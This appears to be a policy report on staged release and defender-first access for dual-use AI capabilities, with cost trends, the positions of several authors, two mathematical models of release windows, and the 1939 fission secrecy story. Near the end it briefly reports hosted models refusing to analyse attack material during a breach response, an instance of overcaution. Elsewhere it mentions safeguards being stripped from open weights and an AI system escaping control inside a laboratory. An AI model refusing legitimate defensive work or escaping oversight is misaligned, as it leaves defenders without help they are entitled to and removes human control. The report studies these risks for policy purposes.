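# Controlling when dual-use AI capabilities become public

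## Controlling who builds and controlling when it is released

Many abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems can be used both to protect and to harm. A program that finds flaws in software helps the owner fix them and an intruder break in. A model that understands virology can assist a vaccine laboratory or someone who wants to make a pathogen. Policy writers call these abilities dual-use capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, also applies the term "dual-use" to whole models with both beneficial and harmful applications.

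A government that wants to limit harm from a dual-use AI capability can decide who may build systems that have it, for instance by licensing developers or restricting sales of the chips needed for training. Or it can let anyone build such a system but control its release by deciding when the public gets it and who may use it before then. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to more people, or releases stronger versions, step by step. During a defender-first window, selected defenders, such as the maintainers of widely used software, have the model before the public does.

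Which approach makes sense depends on how easily other developers can reproduce the capability. A capability is reproducible if others, once they know it is possible, can develop it independently, copy it or steal it. A developer who withholds such a capability can only delay when others get it.

### How a capability spreads

Training an AI model produces its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions) that determine how it responds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains that anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's oversight and remove its safeguards. Many companies therefore offer only hosted models, which users reach through the provider's servers, where the provider can watch for misuse and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

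A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up some control over it. The developer can no longer monitor use, improve the safeguards on copies already in circulation, or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models.

Capabilities pass between developers by several routes, and a release rule at one company blocks only some of them. The simplest route is independent development. A rival who knows that something works can spend money on it with less risk that it will fail. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months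 of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several laboratories developed their own within months, some using several times less computing power for training.

A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a better one. This is called distillation, and it requires only an account with the provider. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling them. Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it considers patchy, that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by much more if the follower wants only one narrow skill. Someone seeking a single dangerous ability might therefore catch up sooner than one would expect from general rankings of models.

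Weights can also get out against the developer's wishes. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its Llama model on request, and within a week somebody had leaked it online. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites this case as a warning about theft as well. Finally, a domestic release rule does not bind a developer in another country, who may publish the weights of a comparable model.

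### The frontier gets dearer and everything behind it gets cheaper

Helen Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the best-known version of the argument for working with delay. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers whichever models are the most advanced at the time, which suits a regulator who wants to know how fast the field is moving. A fixed-capability target covers a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. That level stays dangerous long after the best models have passed it.

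Controlling who builds a capability and controlling when it is released call for different rules because the costs involved move in opposite directions. Costs at the frontier are rising. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites modelling by Epoch AI in which the hardware and energy cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. On that trend, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Using the best model has also become more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of achieving record scores on three standard tests has grown between 3 and 18 times a year.

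The cost of matching a given level of AI performance falls after the frontier has moved past it. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Bernardi and colleagues report that two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of the pace. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a set level of performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed at a fourfold improvement each year, and *The Price of Progress* estimates about threefold from the prices of open models. All three suggest a fast decline, but they are estimates of different quantities, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

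If reaching a level of ability first costs C, and that cost falls by a factor of k each year, a group with budget B can afford it after log(C/B) / log(k) years. If C is $100 million and B is $1 million, the wait is about 4.2 years when k is 3 and 3.3 years when k is 4. A follower with a tenth of the leader's money waits about two years when k is 3. These estimates assume that the follower gets no help from the leader. In practice followers copy and distil, which is probably one reason why AISI found open-weight models only four to seven months behind on its cyber tests in mid-2026.

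The cost of running a model at a given level of capability drops even faster, by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed some 43 million output tokens (word fragments) to answer about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell threefold in eight months. Epoch AI adds that small distilled models tend to be brittle and do better on tests than in other uses, so the trend may overstate their abilities.

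Running costs keep some people out for a while. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026), Nathan Lambert estimated that serving a model about the size he assumed for Anthropic's Claude Mythos would take on the order of 100 high-end chips and $10,000 a day. Far fewer people can pay that than can download a file. But if costs fell at Epoch AI's rate, the same ability would cost $1,000 to $2,000 a day a year later. According to another Epoch AI measurement, models that run on a single consumer graphics card already trail the frontier by a year or less.

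A rule that controls who can build AI to keep a fixed capability away from dangerous people must therefore cover more builders every year. At first it covers a few companies with enormous data centres. Later it has to cover universities and start-ups, and Bernardi and colleagues think it might someday have to cover individual citizens, which they call impractical and undesirable.

### Four positions

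Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, want governments to handle the most capable AI much as they handle fissile material. Their policy is nonproliferation: keeping a capability from spreading to more actors, with no planned end date. The actors they have in mind are terrorists and small pariah states. (For rival great powers they propose deterrence instead.)

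Hendrycks and colleagues rely first on controlling chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Sellers of high-end chips would need licences, inspectors would check that the chips are at their declared locations, and built-in code could disable smuggled chips. Developers would secure their weights against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that they could also stop a superpower's spies. Companies that host models would train them to refuse dangerous requests and would verify customers' identities. States would also agree not to release the weights of models above certain capability thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist. The argument for this strict limit is that nobody can recall published weights, and a single engineered pathogen could kill on an enormous scale.

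The main problem with this plan is the falling cost of a fixed capability. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb, and the enrichment it requires, kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, regulators can feasibly track data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips, but not eight chips in a basement. Much depends on whether cheap models keep narrowing the gap with expensive ones, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes the evidence on that as sparse and ambivalent. If they do, regulators would need either compliance from a great many actors or enforcement built into the hardware, which would take new technology and considerable political will.

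Toner accepts that the capability will spread and asks what society can do before it does. Her "adaptation buffer" is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into widely distributed defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biological attacks, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring for outbreaks. Most of these measures don't require the best AI, and some don't require AI at all.

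She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Limited, targeted restrictions could delay wide availability, and testing models for dangerous abilities before those abilities fully arrive could provide clear warning sooner. In her view, tests by AI companies had already given that warning in 2025 for models that help novices make known pathogens.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation more systematically. They trace harm through five stages, which are the development of a capability, its diffusion, its use, an initial harm and a final impact. Restrictions on AI act on the first two stages, while adaptation takes the spread of the capability as given and acts on the other three. For example, a criminal might use a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff addresses harder to find, so that fewer attacks happen, and it can train staff and limit who may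 open sensitive files, so that fewer attacks succeed. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that what a thief steals is worth less.

Toner limits the argument to misuse by people and excludes the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. She has much less faith in society's ability to adapt to that risk, because societies have long experience with people misusing new tools but none with machines more capable than humans. Controlling the release date would also leave part of this risk unaddressed, since a system could escape control inside the laboratory before any release.

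A buffer helps only if defenders can use it, and Toner concedes that it may be too short. In *Helen Toner* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she contrasted a disaffected teenager, who can use a new model for attacks almost at once, with thousands of infrastructure operators, whose old code takes years to update. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, holding models back could also do harm if public capabilities later rise in one jump, because people who have not lived with the intermediate models may be less prepared for it.

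Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for the thesis that AI is a "normal technology", would focus on defence instead of looking for a chokepoint. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nonproliferation is brittle because one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it, leaving a society that had relied on it with few other protections. Serious enforcement would require licensing model releases and restricting open-weight models, and perhaps hosted ones too. These restrictions would burden companies and ordinary users who have harmed nobody, and they think the resulting delay would be a few months at most.

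Kapoor and Narayanan cite the fuzzer as a precedent, a program that feeds software malformed input until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. Better access to their own systems helped defenders adopt fuzzers as standard protective tools. Kapoor and Narayanan now recommend funding AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, paying outsiders who report flaws, and tightening the screening of DNA orders.

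Advocates of resilience concede, however, that governments are bad at it. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they describe the US record so far as underwhelming. They also acknowledge that earlier transitions did damage. When self-spreading malware first appeared, attackers had the advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds took down major websites. If resilience measures are months or years late, restrictions may be the only protection in the meantime. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the converse worry that attention to access control may divert money and political effort from repairing weak systems.

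Another camp wants wide access promptly because they think it strengthens defence. In July 2026 technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by early August. The signatories argue that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need comparable models, and that many independent teams will find and fix more weaknesses than a few providers can. Closed models can also be breached, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Cybersecurity Dive reported that within days 37 companies had launched an Open Secure AI Alliance to make the same case. Clem Delangue, who heads the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, could cite his company's use of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself during a breach.

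Amodei answered the letter in a statement for Anthropic that month. He agreed with much of it and denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models, but he rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily favours the defender. His counterexample is biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when it goes well. Computing has the same timing problem. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic of open release named Papadatos observes that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The letter's signatories grant that developers lose control of weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace.

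Both sides of this exchange have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or services that gain from free models. These interests don't show whether attackers or defenders benefit more, and the answer may well differ between a software flaw and a biological virus, because only the software flaw can be patched.

### Where the positions meet

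Several of these people see value in holding back a dangerous new model for some months. Toner values the existing pattern, in which the most advanced models stay private and open equivalents arrive months or years later, and she favours nonproliferation if that counts as it. She also finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, mean a delay of a year or two for open releases. Lambert, who defends open-weight models, calls a delay of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing". Kapoor and Narayanan think that government testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. Amodei wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The open letter's signatories disagree most with the others, since they ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models.

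Limits on who builds and limits on release can also support each other. Epoch AI concludes that compute is still the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and that clever methods probably cannot make up for having a tenth as much. Export controls on chips and measures against large-scale distillation can therefore slow followers but not stop them. These measures lengthen the time before followers catch up, and a release rule determines who has the capability during that time. Toner thinks chip controls are useless for keeping a fixed capability from terrorists indefinitely, but much more realistic as a way to reduce the number of players who can build a world-class computing cluster.

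How well the two controls work together still depends on how much time remains before a capability becomes widely available. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about AI. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took it to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could confine powerful hacking capabilities to benign users. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether closing off one provider controls the capability or only who can get it easily. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the open-weight lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. During that lag, controlling who could easily get the capability was still of some use, provided that defenders could get it.

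## When a delay helps defenders

Whether holding back an AI model helps defenders depends on whom the delay affects and what people do with the time. Two papers from 2026 model this mathematically. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that attackers who cannot use the withheld model look for something just as good elsewhere. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the laboratory decides which model attackers have. Both find that early access for defenders can reduce harm, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on which assumption is used.

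### Who finds a substitute first

Commey starts with a laboratory that already has a dual-use model and must choose among four policies. It can offer the model only through controlled access, or open a defender-first window and publish the weights when it ends. It can also publish the weights immediately, either with built-in safeguards or with hardly any restrictions.

People without access will look for a substitute, another model or method that gives them the withheld capability well enough for their purpose. For Commey, substitutes include theft, distillation and the other routes already described, as well as access bought through an intermediary. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, find substitutes at a rate of λS (lambda-S) per year. Excluded defenders, such as the maintainers of small software projects, find them at a rate of λD. The average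 wait is one divided by the rate, so a rate of 2 means half a year. If an actor has several independent routes, their rates add up. For example, if theft would take four years on average (a rate of 0.25) and distillation two (0.5), the combined rate is 0.75 and the average wait is 16 months.

Commey assumes that these rates never change, so an adversary who has searched for a year without success is as likely to succeed next month as one who started yesterday. The chance that an adversary has a substitute by time t is then 1 − e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718.

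Commey compares the two groups by adding up the time each holds the capability, counting later years for less. The discount rate ρ (rho) sets how much less, with a baseline of 0.35 a year. Someone who finds a substitute at time T keeps it from then on, which counts as e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years of access. Averaging over T gives λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), which rises with λ. Since ρ is the same for both groups, restriction gives adversaries more discounted access time than excluded defenders exactly when λS exceeds λD.

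Commey's baseline sets λS at 0.95 and λD at 0.70, so adversaries wait an average of about 13 months for a substitute and excluded defenders wait about 17. Adversaries then get 2.09 discounted years of access and excluded defenders get 1.90, so restriction puts adversaries ahead by a little over two months on average. The defender would still find a substitute first in 42% of cases.

The calculation treats the two searches as independent, which is often wrong. When a foreign company publishes an open-weight model, adversaries and excluded defenders can download it on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the mathematical model rules out such common shocks. If published weights are the main route to the capability, λS and λD are nearly equal, and whoever can use the weights sooner has the advantage.

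### Why faster adversaries do not settle the matter

Commey's formulas show that λS exceeding λD is not enough to conclude that the laboratory should publish, even if withholding mostly hurts the defenders.

Publishing adds capability only for those who would otherwise still be without it. At the baseline rates, 61% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of excluded defenders would have a substitute within a year anyway, so publication would help the remaining 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders. Defenders would gain more if the capability were equally useful to both groups, but it might be more useful for attack. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the capability is worth five times as much to them, so publication adds slightly more to the adversaries' side (0.68 units, against 0.61 for defenders).

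Low-skilled attackers, whom Commey calls opportunistic adversaries, change the comparison further. Commey models them separately because they behave differently from spies and organised criminals. They do not steal weights or train rival models, so their rate of finding substitutes is close to zero and publication gives them almost the whole capability. A high λS is therefore not evidence about these attackers.

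Because publication is permanent, Commey also subtracts a one-time penalty for lasting harm. Defenders who get the model then need time to turn it into working protection.

### The chance that protection arrives in time

Suppose selected defenders get the model τ (tau) years before the public and finish deploying protection at a rate of μ (mu) per year. The defender-first window gives them a real head start only if they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

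The chance of this follows in three steps. The probability that deployment finishes in a very short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt)dt. The probability that adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λS·t). Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every moment from 0 to τ gives

μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that deployment happens before substitution if the window never closes. The second is the chance that at least one of them happens before the public release.

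Suppose adversaries find a substitute after five months on average, so λS is 2.4, and the window lasts half a year. Five months fits AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag, although a lag between release dates is only a rough guide to when a particular adversary gets a substitute. If μ is 2.5, Commey's baseline, deployment takes just under five months on average. The first factor is then 2.5/4.9 = 0.51 and the second is 0.91, so the chance is about 47%. If deployment takes a year on average, μ is 1 and the chance drops to about 24%. Lengthening the window could not raise it above 1/3.4, or 29%.

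| Average time to deploy protection | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (μ = 1) | 17% | 24% | 28% | 29% |
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 36% | 47% | 51% | 51% |
| 2.4 months (μ = 5) | 57% | 66% | 68% | 68% |

With μ at 2.5, doubling the window from six months to twelve adds four percentage points, while doubling the speed of deployment adds nineteen. Commey therefore wants defender-first releases tied to milestones, such as tested patches and the share of important open-source software they cover, since defenders may get little done before a fixed date.

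According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, organisations took a median of 87 days after disclosure to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and 107 days for other flaws. On Commey's assumption that defenders deploy fixes at a constant rate, these medians correspond to a μ of 2.9 and 2.4. But the medians are measured from disclosure, so they leave out the time that defenders with early access need to find the flaw and get a fix written.

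Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) has data on that earlier stage for the large firms that received Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Before receiving it, these firms typically took about 110 days to fix a flaw reported to them by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on researchers' findings. They were no slower afterwards. Adding the 87 days that organisations need gives a rough total of six and a half months, which implies a μ just under 1.9 and, in the example above, a chance of about 38%. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports a more favourable estimate by the firm Tuskira of three to five months from the private report of a flaw to a fix running in a company's systems, which would put μ between 2.4 and 4.

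The formula also ignores that deployment takes several steps in sequence. If the 4.8 months in the example consist of two steps of equal average length, very quick deployments become rarer and the 47% falls to about 40%. A single bottleneck can also cancel gains elsewhere. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a separate mathematical model of flaws and attackers, finds that security depends on the relative speeds of attack, discovery and patching. In its numerical example, AI speeds up patching, but finding flaws then becomes the bottleneck and the number of exploits grows without bound.

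The formula describes one representative deployment. It doesn't account for how many systems the chosen defenders protect, and it assumes that their fixes work and that none of them leaks the model. But protection that arrives after the adversary's substitute still prevents later attacks, so if the chance of a head start is 47%, the window can still be useful in the other 53% of cases.

### The threshold for broad release

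Commey also compares permanent control with immediate publication, in a simplified version where harm is proportional to capability. Let α (alpha) be the yearly harm done by one unit of adversary capability, and qS the units the model adds for a sophisticated adversary. Compared with publication, control delays the harm until the adversary finds a substitute, which prevents a discounted harm of αqS/(λS + ρ). If λS is 2.4 and ρ is 0.35, control prevents only about an eighth of the harm it would prevent if adversaries never found a substitute.

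Nothing else in the comparison depends on λS. As adversaries get faster, the case for control therefore weakens steadily, and the balance can tip towards publication only once. It tips at

λS* = ρθ/(1 − θ).

Here θ (theta) is how much better control is than publication overall when adversaries never find substitutes, as a share of the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do after publication. If θ is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.53 a year, and publication is better once adversaries need less than about 23 months to find substitutes. If θ is 0.9, publication is better only once they need less than about four months.

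The threshold exists only if θ lies between 0 and 1. Severe misuse by low-skilled attackers, or a large penalty for lasting harm, can raise θ above 1, making control better however fast the sophisticated adversaries are. Large benefits from open access, such as privacy, competition and local control, can push θ below 0, making publication better even against slow adversaries. The threshold also falls if many independent defenders find and fix problems that a small selected group would miss, provided that publication reaches enough additional defenders.

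In the extreme case, an adversary already has a substitute for the model. Withholding the model then no longer hinders that adversary, but it may still deprive defenders of it. Control is worthwhile in this case only if the low-skilled misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh the loss of defensive and other benefits.

Built-in safeguards also affect the two kinds of attackers differently. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove them without difficulty, but that the safeguards deter 62% of low-skilled misuse and make defensive work 13% less effective. Safeguards that experts can remove may still be worth having if the misuse they deter outweighs the loss of defence and other benefits.

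### What the simulation can tell

When comparing all four policies, Commey assumes that harm grows more than proportionally with the adversaries' lead. With the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access comes third and nearly unrestricted weights last. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the simulation's two-year maximum.

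Commey then varied 13 inputs at once, in 2,048 combinations. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when the ranges were wider, compared with 33.4% for release with safeguards under the wider ranges. Many of the differences between options were also small, and 118 of the 642 combinations in which the defender-first window was best were near ties.

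In the simulation, the share of controlled access varies more with low-skilled misuse than with adversary speed. It rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of low-skilled misuse to 38.2% in the highest, and falls from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of adversary speeds to 12.9% in the fastest. Within these ranges, at least, a good estimate of low-skilled misuse would be more useful to someone deciding on a release than a good estimate of adversary speed. The size of the benefits from open access matters about as much as low-skilled misuse, since the share falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as those benefits grow.

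### A game between laboratory, defender and adversary

Landolt and colleagues leave out the search for substitutes and describe the contest over each software flaw in more detail. The laboratory moves first and announces its release policy. A defender and an adversary then compete for 48 weeks over up to three flaws, knowing that policy. (Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and the others respond.)

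The laboratory chooses a window of W weeks. The defender has the new model from the start, and the adversary has to use the previous model until week W. If W is zero, both get the new model immediately. The laboratory can also impose an embargo, which leaves both with the previous model.

The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually over nine weeks. The adversary only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once a patch has shipped, the adversary can also find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Each side attempts one step a week, and its AI model determines the chance of success, written κ (kappa). An adversary with a working exploit can use it every week, doing damage in proportion to the number of machines still unpatched.

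The adversary gains whatever the defender loses. Landolt and colleagues work out the best play for both sides in the last week, then work back to the start one week at a time, taking into account what will follow. They repeat this for every possible window. The laboratory's payoff is the defender's result, which includes a small penalty for each action the defender takes, minus a penalty for every week of delay.

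Equal access to better models hardly helps the defender in this game. As both sides advance from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's score rises only from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen's race, in which runners have to keep running to stay where they are. They attribute the result to the defender having more steps to complete. A better model speeds up both sides' work, but it does not make users install patches any faster, so an adversary who is ready earlier has longer to do damage.

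The capability estimates are also part of the explanation. A step with a weekly success rate of κ takes 1/κ weeks on average, and adding up the steps gives each side's total for a single flaw. With GPT-4o, the defender needs about 35 weeks to ship a patch, and the adversary needs about 39 to find the flaw and build an exploit. With Mythos, the defender needs about 10 weeks and the adversary about 7. The defender has more steps in both cases but is still faster with GPT-4o. The order reversed because the estimated success rate for writing exploits rose more than sixfold, while the rates for writing and testing patches rose a little over threefold. If future models improve defence more than offence, equal access could look considerably better.

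Live contests also suggest that attackers do not always have the advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports on competitions in which AI agents attacked and defended the same systems. When defenders also had to keep their services running, their success rate did not differ significantly from attackers' rate of breaking in. But these contests did not include a slow rollout to thousands of users, during which much of the damage in Landolt and colleagues' game occurs.

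Early access lets the defender finish a patch before the adversary finishes an exploit, instead of after. A defender with Mythos ships a patch after about 10 weeks, while an adversary with the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 to build an exploit from scratch. In the full game, early access raises the defender's score from −13.22 to −9.47 and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26.

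To test how much the result depends on their capability estimates, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of success rates for each of four steps from one AI model to the next. The laboratory chose early defender access in 80% to 95% of the draws. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, it did so in 95% of draws, and the median window was 12 weeks with a single flaw. With two flaws, the best window was 24 weeks.

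These percentages are less conclusive than they sound. In this game, holding the adversary back can hardly hurt the defender, because no defenders go without the model and the adversary has no other way to get it. The laboratory only has to decide whether the gain exceeds its delay cost. Landolt and colleagues fixed that cost at 0.05 a week in the draws, a value they picked from a band where a limited window is the best choice. However, they found that early access to Mythos remained best at every delay cost they examined.

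### If the adversary finds a substitute

To test the two papers against each other, suppose the adversary in the second one searches for a substitute at the rate from the earlier example, with an average wait of five months. It then has a 43% chance of finding one before a 12-week window ends, and a 67% chance before a 24-week window ends. On average, the time the defender alone has the new model falls from 12 weeks to about 9, and from 24 weeks to between 14 and 15.

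On the average figures above, a defender with Mythos ships a patch in week 10, and around half the users have installed it by the middle of week 14, leaving the rest exposed. Early access therefore still helps, but less than Landolt and colleagues calculate, and the later weeks of a long window are worth much less than the early ones. As substitution gets faster still, the head start disappears. Commey proves that the best window length then shrinks towards zero if the head start is the window's only benefit and waiting has any downside.

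The more accurate assumption depends on the capability and the date. ExploitBench tests whether a model can write working exploits. Mosk reports that Mythos scored 57.2 on it, while the open-weight GLM-5.2, which came out ten weeks after Anthropic announced its early-access programme, scored 21.4. For that task, the programme's members still had a capability that adversaries could not download. For a simpler task, GLM-5.2 may already have been good enough. A single value of λS for "cyber capability" misses these differences, which is why Commey defines a substitute with respect to a particular use.

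### Where the numbers come from

| Input | Commey | Landolt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When adversaries get the capability | Assumed rate of finding substitutes | Set by the laboratory's window |
| Speed of defensive work | Assumed | Estimated by a panel of language models |
| Installation of patches | Included in the assumed μ | Industry average of 63 days |
| Cost of delay | Assumed | Varied, then fixed at 0.05 a week |
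| Low-skilled attackers | Assumed harm | Left out |
| Excluded defenders | Assumed rate of finding substitutes | Left out |

All of Commey's parameter values are assumptions, and the paper keeps its real-world evidence separate from them. Landolt and colleagues took one important figure from data, the time patches take to reach users. But their results depend on weekly success rates that nobody has observed. They asked five copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, to estimate these rates from published test results.

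*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), earlier work by two of the paper's authors, tested this method by asking such panels to predict how well AI agents would do on three security benchmarks. The predictions of two leading models correlated with the actual results at 0.91 to 0.98. The panels also agreed with human experts on most quantities in three earlier studies. This supports using the panels for rough estimates, although a benchmark score is easier to check than the chance of writing a patch in a given week.

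The method is weaker at showing how uncertain an estimate is. Lorenz and Fritz found that disagreement within a panel only partly tracks the real uncertainty. In one study, after the panellists had seen a summary of each other's views, different personas on the same language model differed by only 0.5 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.4. Landolt and colleagues used a single language model for all five panellists and used the spread among them as the uncertainty in their random draws, so the true range is probably wider. Early access might therefore do better in fewer than 80% to 95% of draws, or the best window might vary more.

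Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and that remain unmeasured:

1. How long sophisticated actors take to get an adequate substitute by any route.
2. How long different kinds of defenders take to get a substitute they may legally use, and what it costs them.
3. How the time from receiving a model to having tested, deployed protection varies.
4. How many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do.
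5. How much additional defence comes from broader participation, and what it costs to turn the capability into protection compared with attack.
6. How often providers' controls block legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether defenders can keep sensitive material from an incident inside their own systems.

There is evidence on some of these items. AISI's comparisons of open and closed models are relevant to the first, but they show when a model was released, not when a criminal group first used it. Mosk's figures cover the vendors' part of the third, but Mosk could not observe whether or when users installed the patches. The fourth had a large effect in Commey's simulation, but it is among the hardest to measure in advance because it concerns people who cannot yet act. There is at least one case for the sixth, in which hosted models refused to analyse attack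 material while Hugging Face was responding to its breach in July 2026.

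## Withheld science: uranium and bird flu

Both mathematical models assume that a laboratory can choose to hold something back. When several laboratories are close to the same result, each also has to trust the others to wait. Physicists tried to arrange such a wait in 1939, after they realised that splitting uranium might lead to a bomb. They failed at first but later succeeded within the United States. In 2011 a US advisory board tried to keep parts of two bird flu papers out of print, but gave up after about four months.

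### Szilard's request

In the early 1930s, before anyone knew how to make a nuclear explosive, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction, in which a neutron sets off a nuclear reaction that releases more neutrons, which set off further reactions. He worried about nuclear explosives, and in 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and secrecy alien to science.

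In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process called fission. If each fission released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction would be possible. Szilard, who had moved to New York, wanted to keep work on this question quiet. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a reaction he thought unlikely and Szilard by assuming it would work.

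On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and said he would send a cable if the physicists in New York agreed to withhold their results. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie the same week about his own fission work but did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the Paris group concluded that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

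The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller talked Fermi into asking the journal to delay printing.

Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled a fuller plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to record who had discovered what first, but the journals would wait to print them until publication was clearly harmless. In the meantime, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The record of submissions would address the main drawback of silence for a scientist, which is losing credit to someone who publishes. Szilard also expected the plan to put pressure on anyone who refused, since the cooperating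 laboratories could read the others' results without revealing their own.

Two prominent British physicists, a group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* quickly agreed to the plan. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could keep truly important results from military experts.

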